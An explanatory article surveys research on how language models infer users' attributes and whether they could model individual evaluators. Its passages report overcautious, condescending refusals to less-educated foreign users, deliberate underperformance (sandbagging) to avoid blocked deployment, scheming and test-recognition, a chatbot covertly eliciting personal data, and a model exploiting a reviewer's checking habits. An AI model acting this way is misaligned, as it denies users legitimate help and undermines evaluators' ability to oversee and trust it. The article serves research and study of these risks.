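# How language models infer who their users are, and whether they can model individual evaluators

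## What it means for a model to infer something about its user

A large language model is a computer program that learns to predict how a piece of text continues by training on a very large body of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. People reveal a lot about themselves to these assistants through their questions, word choice and spelling, and models can often infer a writer's gender or education from a few paragraphs. Sometimes the answers change with what the model infers, although nobody asked for a different answer. This matters for fairness and privacy, and also for safety, because the people who test these models are users too.

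A chat model's only input is one long string of text, made up of the system prompt (instructions from the company that runs the service), the user's messages and the model's own earlier replies. Software cuts the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers, several thousand of them even in a small model. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer recomputes them using the tokens that came before. These lists are the model's *activations*. The model uses the last list to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the string and repeats the process until the reply is complete. The weights, which are the fixed numbers used in these computations, do not change during a conversation. A model's information about its user therefore comes either from regularities about people in general,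 which it learned in training, or from the text it receives.

That text can include more than the user typed. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues point out in *User awareness in frontier models* that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, adds the user's account e-mail address to the text, and that a model may also find a name in project settings or in files of notes about the user.

A *user attribute* is a fact about the person, such as age, gender, education, nationality or expertise. A *cue* is anything in the text that bears on an attribute. When cues change a model's answers even though the user did not offer them as instructions, this is usually called *implicit personalization*. *IP-Dialog* (2025) defines it as a two-step process in which the model infers the attributes relevant to a question, then uses them in its reply. The steps can fail separately, which is one reason the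 evidence is easy to misread.

### Five things that studies measure

"The model knows that this user is a woman" can mean several things. It may be a claim about the *information in the text*, that is, what could be concluded from the conversation by an ideal reader who knew exactly how often each kind of person writes each kind of sentence. This information depends on people and their writing, not on any model. No model can reliably do better than the ideal reader, and a model can do much worse.

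The *elicited guess* is the model's answer when asked directly about the user. It is easy to measure but also easy to distort, since a model may refuse to comment on a user's race and still have a guess. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used multiple-choice questions because a model answering an open-ended question may refuse, hedge or give an answer outside the list of possible values.

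A model can also act on an assumption that it never states. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro, and if the user asks about "the capital", it answers Paris. If the user had mentioned the Shibuya Crossing in Tokyo instead, the model would have given the rate for the yen and answered Tokyo. A model's *revealed belief* about a user is the attribute it assumes when answering other questions. This belief may be false, since the user could be a Canadian back from a holiday. "Belief" here is shorthand for a pattern in the answers and makes no claim about an inner life.

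The *user model* is information about the user in the activations that also affects the answers. To test whether the information is there, researchers train a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts a property, here a user attribute, from the activations. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, add an unfinished sentence such as "I think the race of this user is" to a conversation, record the activations at that point and use the probe to predict the user's group. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers use *steering*, which means changing the activations while the model runs, for instance by adding the pattern that the probe associates with "female", and checking whether the answers change. Choi and colleagues ask for both kinds of evidence, but concede that even together they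 do not identify the model's "true" representation of the user, which may not be a well-defined object.

Finally, an inference can have an *effect on the answer*, such as a shorter explanation, a different list of neighbourhoods, or a refusal. A different answer doesn't by itself show that the model inferred something about the user. Someone who mentions clothing design and asks for gift ideas will get different suggestions from someone who mentions football, and the topic alone can explain that, even if the model inferred nothing about gender. To show that inferred gender caused the difference, an experiment has to hold the topic fixed, or edit the user model and leave the text unchanged.

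Neplenbroek and colleagues built conversations in which these quantities differ. A simulated user greets the model without giving any personal detail, then spends six rounds asking for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies and character traits stereotypically associated with one group, such as miso soup for Asian users. The researchers then asked the model directly, "What is my race?" Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, the three small open models in the study, named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers, and the same held for the other attributes. The probe on Gemma's activations nonetheless chose "Asian" in 98.8% of the conversations with Asian-coded topics, against 7.4% of those with neutral topics. On Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. When the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", the story included Korean street food and K-pop. It is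 harder to say what the text itself supported, but it was probably not much, because many people who like miso soup are not Asian and a simulated user has no race.

Stating the attribute did not always prevent a wrong inference. In one conversation, a man says he is a man and then talks about clothing design, and Gemma comes to treat him as a woman.

A high probe reading in a templated chat may not carry over to real conversations. Holmov and colleagues trained a probe of this type on stated cues and scored it on a scale where 1 is perfect. On Llama 3.1, it scored 0.99 on text of the same artificial kind but only 0.43 when it had to match the model's own multiple-choice guesses about users in natural conversations. The festival story does not depend on any probe, though, and the gap between what a model states and how it answers is not limited to small models from 2024. Zhong and colleagues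 found that the answers of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5 shifted when the user appeared to be a well-known AI researcher, while the models' visible reasoning mentioned the user's identity in 0.84% of trials.

### How cues add up

Why can a few lines of text be enough? Take an example in which all the numbers are invented. A user either works in health care or does not, and before reading anything one gives the two possibilities equal chances, that is, odds of 1 to 1. The user writes "BP" for blood pressure. Health-care workers do this three times as often as other people, so the cue has a *likelihood ratio* of 3 and the odds become 3 to 1. Then the user gives a dose in milligrams per kilogram, which health-care workers do twice as often:

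posterior odds = prior odds × first ratio × second ratio = 1 × 3 × 2 = 6

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of 6/7, or about 86%. Two fairly weak cues have produced a fairly confident guess.

Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the cues are independent within each group. Health-care workers who write "BP" must be as likely as their colleagues to give doses per kilogram, and the same must hold among everybody else. Suppose that most outsiders who write "BP" are copying from a hospital letter that also contains the dose. Among people who have already written "BP", the dose may then be equally common in both groups. In that case its ratio is 1 instead of 2, so the odds stay at 3 to 1 and the right answer is 75%. The error grows with the number of cues. Starting from even odds, multiplying ten cues with a ratio of 2 each gives odds of 1,024 to 1, but if they all repeat the same fact, the correct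 odds are 2 to 1. Six dishes from one cuisine are closer to one cue than to six, which may be part of what went wrong in the miso soup conversations.

The starting odds matter as much as the cues. If only one user in twenty works in health care, the odds start at 1 to 19, and the same two independent cues bring them to 6 to 19, or 24%. Models also have starting assumptions, which seem to depend on how one asks. Holmov and colleagues averaged the user representations of three models, including Llama 3.1, and the average decoded as a male, European user with a middle income. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 to write a story about the user in the third person, the character was almost always female. The odds calculation is a way to judge what the text supports, and a language model may not combine cues by multiplying odds.

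### From a category to a person

All of this concerns categories of people. The gap between knowing someone's category and knowing who they are can be measured in bits, which the digital-rights group EFF uses to measure how close a fact comes to identifying someone. A fact that is true of a share *p* of all people carries −log₂ *p* bits of information, so a fact true of half of them carries 1 bit and halves the number of candidates. A two-way attribute carries at most 1 bit on average, because a rare value is more informative but seldom occurs. Singling out one person among 8 billion takes log₂ 8,000,000,000, or just under 33 bits. A model that is certain of its user's gender still has about 4 billion candidates left.

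Longer lists of attributes narrow down who someone is less than one might expect. Holmov and colleagues read 13 attributes from their models, including continent, education, income, political orientation and emotional state, with two to six possible values each. That makes about 2.8 million combinations, or at most 21.4 bits, and some 2,900 people would share each combination if the world's population were spread evenly over them. But people are spread unevenly, and attributes overlap just as cues do. EFF's example is the star sign, which gives 3.58 bits to someone who knows nothing else about a person, but none to someone who already knows their birthday. Bits are also only a rough guide to identification in practice. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, fitted a statistical model to 476 curves of identification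 accuracy, and it strongly outperformed rules of thumb based on entropy, the quantity that these bits measure.

A model can also single a person out without knowing much about them. A name, or a prose style that the model recognises, can supply all 33 bits without showing how that person will react to a bad argument. A model could learn someone's habits over a long exchange without ever having their name. The relevant concept is the *individuated model*, a representation of one person that predicts more about them than their group memberships do. To test for one, a researcher could have the model predict how a forty-year-old nurse in Ohio will answer some questions from her age, job and state alone, then predict again with her earlier answers to other questions added. If the predictions improve, and if her earlier answers do not improve predictions for other forty-year-old nurses in Ohio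 just as much, the model has picked up something about her in particular.

The evidence is mixed on whether models infer an individual's views and preferences or rely on what is typical of their group. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (2025) compared predictions based on people's demographics with predictions based on their earlier stances. Each improved on a baseline that had neither, using both worked best in most cases, and their relative value varied considerably by subject. So earlier stances contain information that demographics miss, and models can use it. *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), which tests whether models pick up preferences from long chat histories, is less encouraging. Accuracy was 48.9% for preferences that fitted a stereotype of the user, 41.6% for neutral ones and 33.0% for preferences that went against the stereotype. A model that relied only on the history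 should not show this pattern, so the models seem to have filled gaps with what is typical of the user's group.

### Why evaluators matter

An *evaluator* is a person who tests, rates or trains a model, or reviews its work. Evaluators mostly interact with the model through text and leave cues, as other users do, but developers rely on their judgement when deciding whether a model is safe to release. The concern is that a model might scheme. *Training Natural Schemers* (Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues, 2026) uses Joe Carlsmith's definition, under which an AI system schemes if it does what its developers want while it believes they are training or testing it, and follows its own goals when it believes they are not.

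A scheming model would first have to tell a test from ordinary use, which means guessing about the situation, not about a particular person. Models were already fairly good at this in 2025. Fortune (2025), citing Anthropic's technical report, reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised when it was being tested. Needham and colleagues asked models to sort a mix of real tests and real conversations, and report that the models' written reasoning showed a nuanced grasp of the strategies evaluators use to build tests, which is knowledge of evaluators as a class.

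A model may predict what an evaluator will catch better from that person's habits than from categories such as age or employer. Suppose two hypothetical reviewers, Anna and Ben, have the same age, degree and employer, and each catches half of the faults in a model's reports. Anna finds every arithmetic error but never opens a cited source, while Ben checks every source but skips the arithmetic. A model that had only the average for such reviewers would estimate a 50% chance that either of them would catch a false citation. A model that had learned Anna's habits would put her chance at zero. If a model behaved well only when it expected misbehavior to be caught, that knowledge would remove its reason to cite accurately in reports she reviews.

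None of this shows that any model has such aims. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) splits the claim that AI systems scheme into several: that they have goals that diverge from human ones, that they tend to pursue these goals on their own, and that they know of the divergence and hide it. It accepts that scheming is possible in theory and treats whether it happens as an empirical question. An accurate picture of an evaluator would make it easier for a model to hide its goals, but is not evidence about what those goals are. Such a picture can also help the evaluator. *Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes using a model's internal representations to mimic what human evaluators believe, so that training can recover the right values from their feedback even where they misunderstood what the AI did.

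Inferences about users matter for a more immediate reason, even if no model ever schemes. Many safety tests use made-up people at made-up companies. Zhong and colleagues argue that such tests may systematically miss behaviour that depends on a real, recognisable person being in the conversation, although the behavioural shifts they measured were not obviously harmful.

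## How well models guess a writer's attributes when asked

The simplest way to find out what a model infers about a writer is to give it some of their text and ask. To score the guess, researchers need texts by people whose attributes they know, and such texts are scarce. Much of the difference in results between studies probably comes from how researchers worked around this shortage.

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on comments by 520 Reddit users. The models had to guess eight attributes of each user: age, sex, education, occupation, income, relationship status, place of birth and current location. The prompt cast the model as an expert investigator in a guessing game and told it to reason step by step before listing three guesses per attribute. The first guess of GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, was right in 85.5% of cases (*top-1 accuracy*),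 and at least one of its three guesses was right in 95.2% (*top-3 accuracy*).

Accuracy was highest for sex (97.8%), followed by place of birth (92.7%), relationship status (91.5%) and location (86.2%). It was 78.3% for age, counting guesses within five years of the label as correct. Occupation (71.6%), education (67.8%) and income (62.5%) were harder. Larger models did better. The smallest version of Llama 2 scored 51%, and a version ten times the size scored 66%.

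Some of the inferences draw on knowledge that few human readers have. In one example, which the researchers modelled on real comments, a writer complains about always getting stuck at an intersection waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4 places the writer in Melbourne, where drivers make hook turns. GPT-4 also processed the profiles in under half an hour for about $20, whereas two people needed 112 hours to label them by hand, which would cost about $2,250 at $20 an hour.

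### Which facts the test covers

Staab and colleagues drew their 520 users at random from people who had posted in at least one of 381 forums that they expected to be revealing, such as forums for residents of Houston, nurses, mothers or divorced men. They labelled the users' attributes themselves by reading the comments, so the test included only attributes that a human reader could guess. With eight attributes per user, there were 4,160 possible facts. The researchers found labels for 1,184 of them and scored the models on the 1,066 about which the labeller was at least "quite certain". The 85.5% accuracy therefore covers only about a quarter of the possible facts. The right answers for the rest are unknown, and a model would presumably do worse on them.

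Many of the labels needed little inference. Labellers rated each one's hardness from 1 (the text states the fact) to 5 (finding it takes considerable effort even with a search engine). About 74% were rated 1 or 2, and the labelling guide's example of a 2 is a writer who mentions his wife and their second child. But when the researchers blanked out names, places, dates, ages and numbers with a commercial anonymisation tool, GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the hardest labels fell by only 8 points. The model was evidently using cues that the tool left in place, such as regional slang.

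The labels are the researchers' guesses, so "accuracy" here means agreement with the researchers. A second labeller went over about a quarter of the data and agreed with the first on 222 of 246 labels. On those 222, GPT-4's top-1 accuracy rose to 92.7%. This shows that careful readers tend to draw the same conclusion from a text, but that conclusion can still be wrong. If two people and a model all infer that a writer who discusses beard oil is a man, the test counts the model's answer as correct even if the writer is a woman.

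Staab and colleagues partly answered this worry with a separate test on Twitter users of known gender, half of them women, from a 2018 competition called PAN. GPT-4 read 100 tweets from each of 1,900 people and got 90.2% right. The best competition entry, a specialised program trained on 3,000 labelled authors, had scored 82.2% on a different sample. GPT-4 can therefore guess gender from text. The gap between 90.2% and the 97.8% on Reddit may roughly show how much selection and labelling helped, but tweets and Reddit comments also differ in other ways.

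The models may also have read the comments in training. To check, the researchers gave several models the beginning of each of the 720 longest comments and asked for the next 50 tokens. The continuations matched the originals only for things like well-known web addresses, two old jokes and a paragraph of law. This rules out most word-for-word recall but not vaguer knowledge of a person. A model that recognises a prolific author may know facts that aren't in the text it was given.

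The problem is much larger when the model can look people up. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with web access, only the usernames of 1,384 X users. They report reasonable accuracy but think these accounts were most likely in the training data of models such as ChatGPT. For accounts the researchers had created themselves, the models relied on first names and profile pictures to infer gender and political orientation. This is a good test of what a stranger could find out with a chatbot, but it has little to do with inference from a few lines of text.

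### How sure the models are

In 2024 another group tested GPT-3.5 on essays from profiles on the dating site OkCupid, about 300 words per person. The writers had listed their own gender, sexual orientation, education, ethnicity and age in the profiles. The researchers excluded essays with words that gave away the writer's gender, which barely changed the results. They recorded the probability the model gave to each option, not just its top guess, and computed a *Brier score*, which measures how far the probabilities are from the true answers.

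Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.9 that the writer is a woman and 0.1 that he is a man. If she is a woman, the score is the sum of the squared errors:

(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

If a model gives a 90% probability that the writer is a woman and 10% that the writer is a man, and the writer is a man, its Brier score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62. A perfect score is 0 and the worst possible is 2. A 50–50 answer always scores 0.5, so a confident mistake scores much worse than a 50–50 answer.

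The group compared GPT-3.5 with a baseline that gave everyone the proportions of the whole sample. For gender, the model scored 0.27 against the baseline's 0.50, where lower is better, and its top guess was right 86% of the time. It also did well on ethnicity (82% right) and on whether the writer had a college degree (79%). It did worse than the baseline on sexual orientation, where it was right 67% of the time. Always answering "straight" would have been right 93% of the time. The model had found cues for a rare attribute and given them too much weight, ignoring how rare the attribute was.

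When asked whether a writer was over 30, GPT-3.5 was right 66% of the time, against 53% for the baseline. Its Brier score was still slightly worse, 0.53 against 0.50, because it was too confident in its wrong answers. When the researchers adjusted its probabilities to match how often it was actually right, its Brier score improved to 0.31 and its accuracy barely changed.

People write about themselves on dating sites, so a model could do well from topic alone, without using style. The group also ran the gender test on student essays that were too recent to be in the training data. Teachers or examiners had set the topics, so the writers' choice of subject gave away much less. Accuracy fell from about 90% to 80%. Some of the remaining accuracy presumably comes from style, although students can still reveal themselves in the examples they pick. The result also makes memorisation an unlikely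 explanation for most of the dating-profile score.

### Age and personality

Age was hard to guess from Reddit posts as well as from the dating essays. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson needed a program to profile people on social media, so they tested two models on single Reddit posts. They used GPT-4o without extra training, and they trained RoBERTa, a much smaller language model from 2019, on several thousand labelled posts. On gender, GPT-4o scored 0.76 and RoBERTa 0.72. On age, with five brackets to choose from, GPT-4o scored 0.41 and RoBERTa 0.66.

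They tested GPT-4o on only 100 posts, so the margin of error is about 8 points either way and the difference on gender means little. A gap of 25 points on age is too large for that explanation. So the posts, or the mix of ages among their authors, held information that GPT-4o did not use. RoBERTa had one advantage that has nothing to do with reading: its training showed it how common each bracket was in this dataset, and GPT-4o had to supply its own assumption. The misses weren't random, either. GPT-4o's wrong answers often fell close to the correct bracket, and when Yu and colleagues later used it to profile 218 volunteers, the volunteers' feedback indicated that it tended to guess too young. (Some companies run separate age-prediction classifiers to spot minors, but those are different systems, and how well they work is no evidence about what a chat model infers.)

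Models guess personality poorly, though it would be more useful than age for predicting how a particular evaluator will react. In *Large language models can infer psychological dispositions of social media users*, Peters and Matz (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the last 200 status updates from each of 1,000 Facebook users who had taken a 100-question personality test. The models rated each user from 1 to 5 on the "Big Five" traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). The average correlation between these ratings and the users' test results was 0.29, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The ratings therefore account for roughly 8% (0.29 squared) of the differences between people.

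The models' accuracy was low, but it is hard to do much better. For 68 of these users, Facebook friends had filled in a short version of the same test about them, and the friends' ratings had an average correlation of 0.30 with the users' own. The models did about as well as these friends, and about as well as programs trained specifically for this task. People's questionnaire answers about themselves may be hard for anyone else to predict.

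The errors again differed by group. Women rated themselves slightly more agreeable than men did, and the models exaggerated the difference several-fold. On conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism, both models' ratings were further off for men. Yet the models ranked men relative to each other about as well as they ranked women. Their ratings were skewed for men and women as groups, but they had a modest ability to tell individuals apart.

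### From posts to chats

Almost everything so far concerns text that people wrote for other people to read. Chat users, by contrast, mostly ask for things, and much of what they paste in is about someone else. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had Llama 3.3 list lasting facts about users from real conversations with ChatGPT and from artificial ones that other researchers had generated to test personalization. Human annotators then judged whether the text supported each item. The share of problematic items was 22% higher for the real conversations.

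More than half of the doubtful items were overgeneralisations, such as concluding from one translation request that the user "is learning French". In another 16%, the model mistook the content of a task for a fact about the user. For example, it attributed five years of marketing experience in a fictional cover letter to the user. The annotators agreed only modestly, and they judged whether the text supported each item, not whether it was true. However, a test on Reddit posts would not reveal these kinds of mistakes.

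Newer models missed many such mistakes without detailed instructions. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both from 2026, to find the problematic items, the models found 48% and 58% of them. With a prompt that spelled out the common errors, the models found 97% and 93%, but they also rejected many items that the annotators had accepted, and their overall accuracy fell.

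This is a reason to be careful with high scores on synthetic conversations. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026), a model read 240 of them, and its first guess was right for 76.5% of the attributes it inferred. One of its three guesses was right for 94.3%, but for some attributes three guesses cover most of the possible values.

*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) has the best data for judging guesses about chat users. In February 2026, 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories and reported their age, gender and country. The researchers removed messages in which users said outright who they were and asked Llama 3.3 to guess from the rest. They scored the guesses with weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both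 missing members of a group and wrongly putting people into it. Llama scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age in four brackets, all well above what always naming the largest group would achieve. The country score may be inflated, because users wrote in several languages and the filter looked for statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity. The language of a message or the name of a city could therefore have remained as a cue.

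Llama took half of the women for men. It assigned about a quarter of the Nigerians and half of the Pakistanis to the wrong country, often the US or UK, and got the age of every user aged 45 or over wrong. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the model's explanations and found four assumptions behind the errors: technical topics suggest a man, technical skill a Westerner, fluent English an American and contemporary interests a young person. An average score can hide such systematic errors, especially when most users belong to one group. Of the 212 Indian donors who shared additional data, 174 were men, so a program that always answered "man" would have been right about 82% of them while getting every woman wrong.

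A chatbot can ask questions to draw out cues instead of waiting for them. Staab and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 playing both sides, because deceiving real people would have been unethical. One copy posed as a friendly conversation partner while secretly trying to find out the user's age, sex and place of residence. Before each reply, it wrote private notes on what it already knew. Then it made up a personal anecdote and asked a harmless-sounding question whose answer would narrow the possibilities. The other copy played a user with an invented profile and was told not to reveal these facts.

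In one conversation the simulated user was a 31-year-old male software engineer in Zurich. The chatbot claimed to live in Canada and asked how he coped with coding in winter. He mentioned clearing snow from the driveway, and later ski slopes and fondue at the Christmas market. The notes narrowed his home to a mountainous part of Europe and listed the snow clearing as a tentative sign that he was male.

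Over 224 such conversations, the chatbot's first guess was right 59.2% of the time: 67.9% for sex, 60.3% for location and 49.6% for age. Accuracy might be higher or lower with real users, because the simulated users gave the cues that GPT-4 associates with a Swiss engineer, and the guessing model had the same associations.

### How little text is enough

Set side by side, the studies suggest that more text makes for better guesses.

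| Text from each person | Model | Source | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Reddit post | GPT-4o | Yu and colleagues | 76% | 41% (five brackets) |
| At least five minutes on a mock social network | GPT-4o | Yu and colleagues | 78% | 43% |
| About 300 words of dating profile | GPT-3.5 | the 2024 experiment | 86% | 66% (two brackets) |
| 100 tweets | GPT-4 | Staab and colleagues | 90% | not tested |
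| Reddit comments, up to about 3,000 tokens | GPT-4 | Staab and colleagues | 98% | 78% (within five years) |

But the rows also differ in model, labels and kind of text, and the last row has the most favourable selection. Comparing different amounts of text within one study is safer. Peters and Matz found that 20 status updates, or about 340 words, gave a substantial part of the accuracy that 200 did. Zaman and Garimella found that most of the signal for gender and country in the ChatGPT histories came in the first 5% of a history. The donors had sent about a thousand messages each on average, so 5% is still around fifty messages.

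Staab and colleagues tested GPT-4 on very short text by having it guess one attribute from a single generated reply to a question. It was right for 94.7% of the replies that more or less stated the attribute and 64.7% of the hardest ones. They had discarded replies that didn't contain the attribute at all, so these figures measure how well the model uses a cue when there is one, not how often a short message contains one.

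These accuracy figures come from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, all well behind the models of 2026. Current models may guess more accurately, but it is hard to guess by how much, because a text contains only so much information about its writer. The 2024 experiment found no clear improvement from GPT-3.5 to a version of GPT-4 released that spring, possibly because of this limit.

### Questions without a cue

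*DAIQ* (Panda, Patel and colleagues, 2025) tested what models do when the text reveals almost nothing about its writer. The researchers gave 18 models 212 everyday questions, such as how to improve a credit score or what to know before going on a cruise. For each question, the model had to describe the person asking as male or female, white or Black, low or high income, urban or rural, and low or high education. The researchers count declining to answer as the only correct response.

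GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok-4 guessed almost every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. The models that guessed described the writer mostly as a well-educated, well-off white person in a city, and usually as a man. GPT-4.1 mini, for instance, attributed 157 questions to men and 53 to women. The questions attributed to women were mainly about care, planning and teaching.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. The prompt offered only two options per attribute, told the model to choose the best ones and never mentioned "unknown" as an option, so a model that picked one was following instructions. When Panda and colleagues added "Unknown" and told the models not to rely on stereotypes, the models stopped making most of these guesses, although some about education remained and Claude 3.5 Haiku kept guessing more than the others.

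The questions may also contain cues. A topic is a cue if one group asks about it more often than another, and an ideal reader might put the probability that a question about start-up funding came from a man slightly above 50%. It would be a mistake to treat that probability as knowledge, but a forced choice between two words can't distinguish a model that is 55% sure from one that is 95% sure. A Brier score could distinguish them if there were true labels to compute it from.

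Panda and colleagues also tested whether the guesses were related to how the models normally answer. They had three models answer each question once without any information about the user, once for a man and once for a woman. The answer without user information was slightly closer to the one for the gender that the model had guessed. Where GPT-4.1 mini had guessed "male", the average distance in meaning was 0.93 to the answer for a man and 0.96 to the answer for a woman. The models may assume a gender whenever they answer, or the topic of a question may shape both the guess and the usual answer. GPT-5 may still make assumptions about its users that it doesn't state, since Neplenbroek and colleagues found that Gemma almost never named a race that a probe could read from its activations.

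## Wrong answers and refusals for some kinds of user

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a user's education affects a model's accuracy. They put a short biography of the user before questions from TruthfulQA, a set that targets common misconceptions. Some biographies described a "very educated" person and others a "very uneducated" one. The models answered less accurately when the biography described an uneducated user, and the researchers called this *sandbagging*.

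"Sandbagging" now usually means that a model hides its abilities because showing them would work against it. *Lessons from a Chimp* describes a model that did worse on a test after learning that a score above 50% would prevent its deployment. The original idea was narrower. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (Vaugrante, Niepert and Hagendorff, 2024) describes it as the hypothesis that a model may underperform when the user seems unable to solve the task or verify the answer.

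The 2022 experiment could not settle the question. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) point out in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* that it used a single question set and models that the public could not access. It also did not report the models' accuracy without a biography, so the uneducated users may have got worse answers than usual, or the educated users may have got better ones.

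### Invented biographies

Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3 on the 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ, all multiple-choice. They put a biography before each question and compared the results with a control in which the model saw only the question. Only correct choices counted towards accuracy, so a refusal lowered the score as much as a mistake.

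The main biographies crossed education with English proficiency. Dr. Sharon Williams is a Harvard-trained neuroscientist who plays the violin. Dr. Anika Patel is an astrophysicist from Mumbai who writes imperfect English. Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, "didn't get much schoolin'" and fixes old cars. Alexei comes from a Russian village, had little schooling and writes broken English.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for the less educated users and for the non-native speakers than in the control. The evidence was weaker on SciQ, where Claude clearly did worse for the less educated users, the result for Llama 3 was borderline, and GPT-4's small drops in accuracy could have been due to chance. Users like Alexei, with little schooling and poor English, got the least accurate answers.

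Country of origin made a difference mainly for Claude. In one experiment the researchers adapted the web pages of real PhD students, changing the names, countries and universities. Claude's accuracy on TruthfulQA was 78.2% in the control, 75.8% for an Iranian man and 72.3% for an Iranian woman, but 82.2% for a Chinese man and 81.0% for a Chinese woman. The gaps were much larger on SciQ when the biographies described people with little schooling. Claude scored about 92% for Americans, 84% for Chinese users and 80% for Iranians, against 95.6% in the control.

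Jimmy and Sharon differ in much more than education, so the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies with very similar language and identical hobbies, changing only the schooling. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Model and question set | No biography | US, educated | US, little schooling | Iran, educated | Iran, little schooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
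| GPT-4, TruthfulQA | 81.0 | 79.9 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 80.2 |
| GPT-4, SciQ | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 95.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus, TruthfulQA | 78.2 | 76.5 | 74.1 | 77.4 | 66.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus, SciQ | 95.6 | 94.1 | 91.7 | 94.8 | 69.3 |
| Llama 3, TruthfulQA | 44.1 | 48.5 | 45.7 | 48.4 | 50.1 |
| Llama 3, SciQ | 88.7 | 67.4 | 74.3 | 77.0 | 66.0 |

GPT-4 showed no significant difference in this experiment. Claude did, and its SciQ score fell by 26 points for the Iranian user with little schooling. Llama 3's results are hard to interpret because every biography in this set lowered its SciQ score by more than 11 points, while the earlier PhD-student biographies had not lowered it. Llama 3 also scored lower for the educated American than for the uneducated one.

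Claude also refused foreign users with little schooling more often. It declined 10.9% of their questions, compared with 3.6% in the control and 3.0% to 3.8% for the other groups. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused no more often with a biography than without one. Claude refused some less educated users from Iran or Russia when they asked about nuclear power, anatomy, drugs, Judaism or the 9/11 attacks. When asked which bombs release much more of their energy as heat than conventional ones, Claude answered "nuclear" in the control but told a Russian user that it would rather not discuss explosives and suggested talking about fishing.

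Poole-Dayan and colleagues read the refusals and found condescending, patronising or mocking language in 43.7% of Claude's refusals to less educated users. The share was below 1% for educated users and for the other two models. Claude told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". In other replies it imitated the user's broken English, sometimes while giving the right answer.

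Few people introduce themselves like this before a science question, and the researchers acknowledge that biographies written by a language model tend towards caricature, which may exaggerate the results. Jimmy says he had little schooling, so even with better biographies the experiment would test whether a model uses an attribute it has been given, not whether it can infer one from a few cues.

Real users may give misleading cues about their expertise. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) studied people who took an exam with an AI assistant. The novices often copied the wording of the exam questions, so their messages were longer and contained more jargon than the experts' messages. A model that judged expertise by wording could have mistaken the novices for experts. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) labelled 25,033 conversations with Microsoft's Copilot by how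 much expertise the user showed and how much the reply assumed. The reply assumed more than the user showed in 57.4% of conversations and less in only 4.2%. In ordinary use, replies that are too advanced for the user may therefore be more common than replies that are too basic.

### Real conversations before the question

Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025), in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, used real conversations instead of biographies. They took 8,011 conversations from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people of known age, gender, ethnicity and background talked to 21 models. They put each conversation before each test question, as if the same user had gone on to ask it. The questions covered medical symptoms, legal rights, eligibility for US government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The answers should not have depended on who was asking,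 and a doctor checked this for the medical questions. The researchers tested Qwen3, a Chinese open model, and a large version of Llama 3, and recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer on the yes-or-no questions.

They then counted the questions on which the answers differed significantly between two groups of users. Chance would produce a significant difference on about 5% of them. The share was over 50% in some of the five areas, both for Black compared with white users and for women compared with men. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they qualified for benefits, although the rules do not depend on gender. The models were also less likely to advise older users to see a doctor about the same symptoms, and more likely to give them politically conservative answers to factual questions. Recommended salaries differed by just over $400 at most.

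Many of these differences are small. With thousands of conversations per question, even a tiny shift in probability can be statistically significant. Averaged over all the questions in an area, the differences by gender and ethnicity were mostly around 0.1 or less in log odds. A shift of 0.1 turns a 50% chance of "yes" into about 52.5%. Individual questions may show larger shifts that cancel out in the average. But the researchers chose the medical and legal questions each model was most uncertain about, where answers are easiest to shift.

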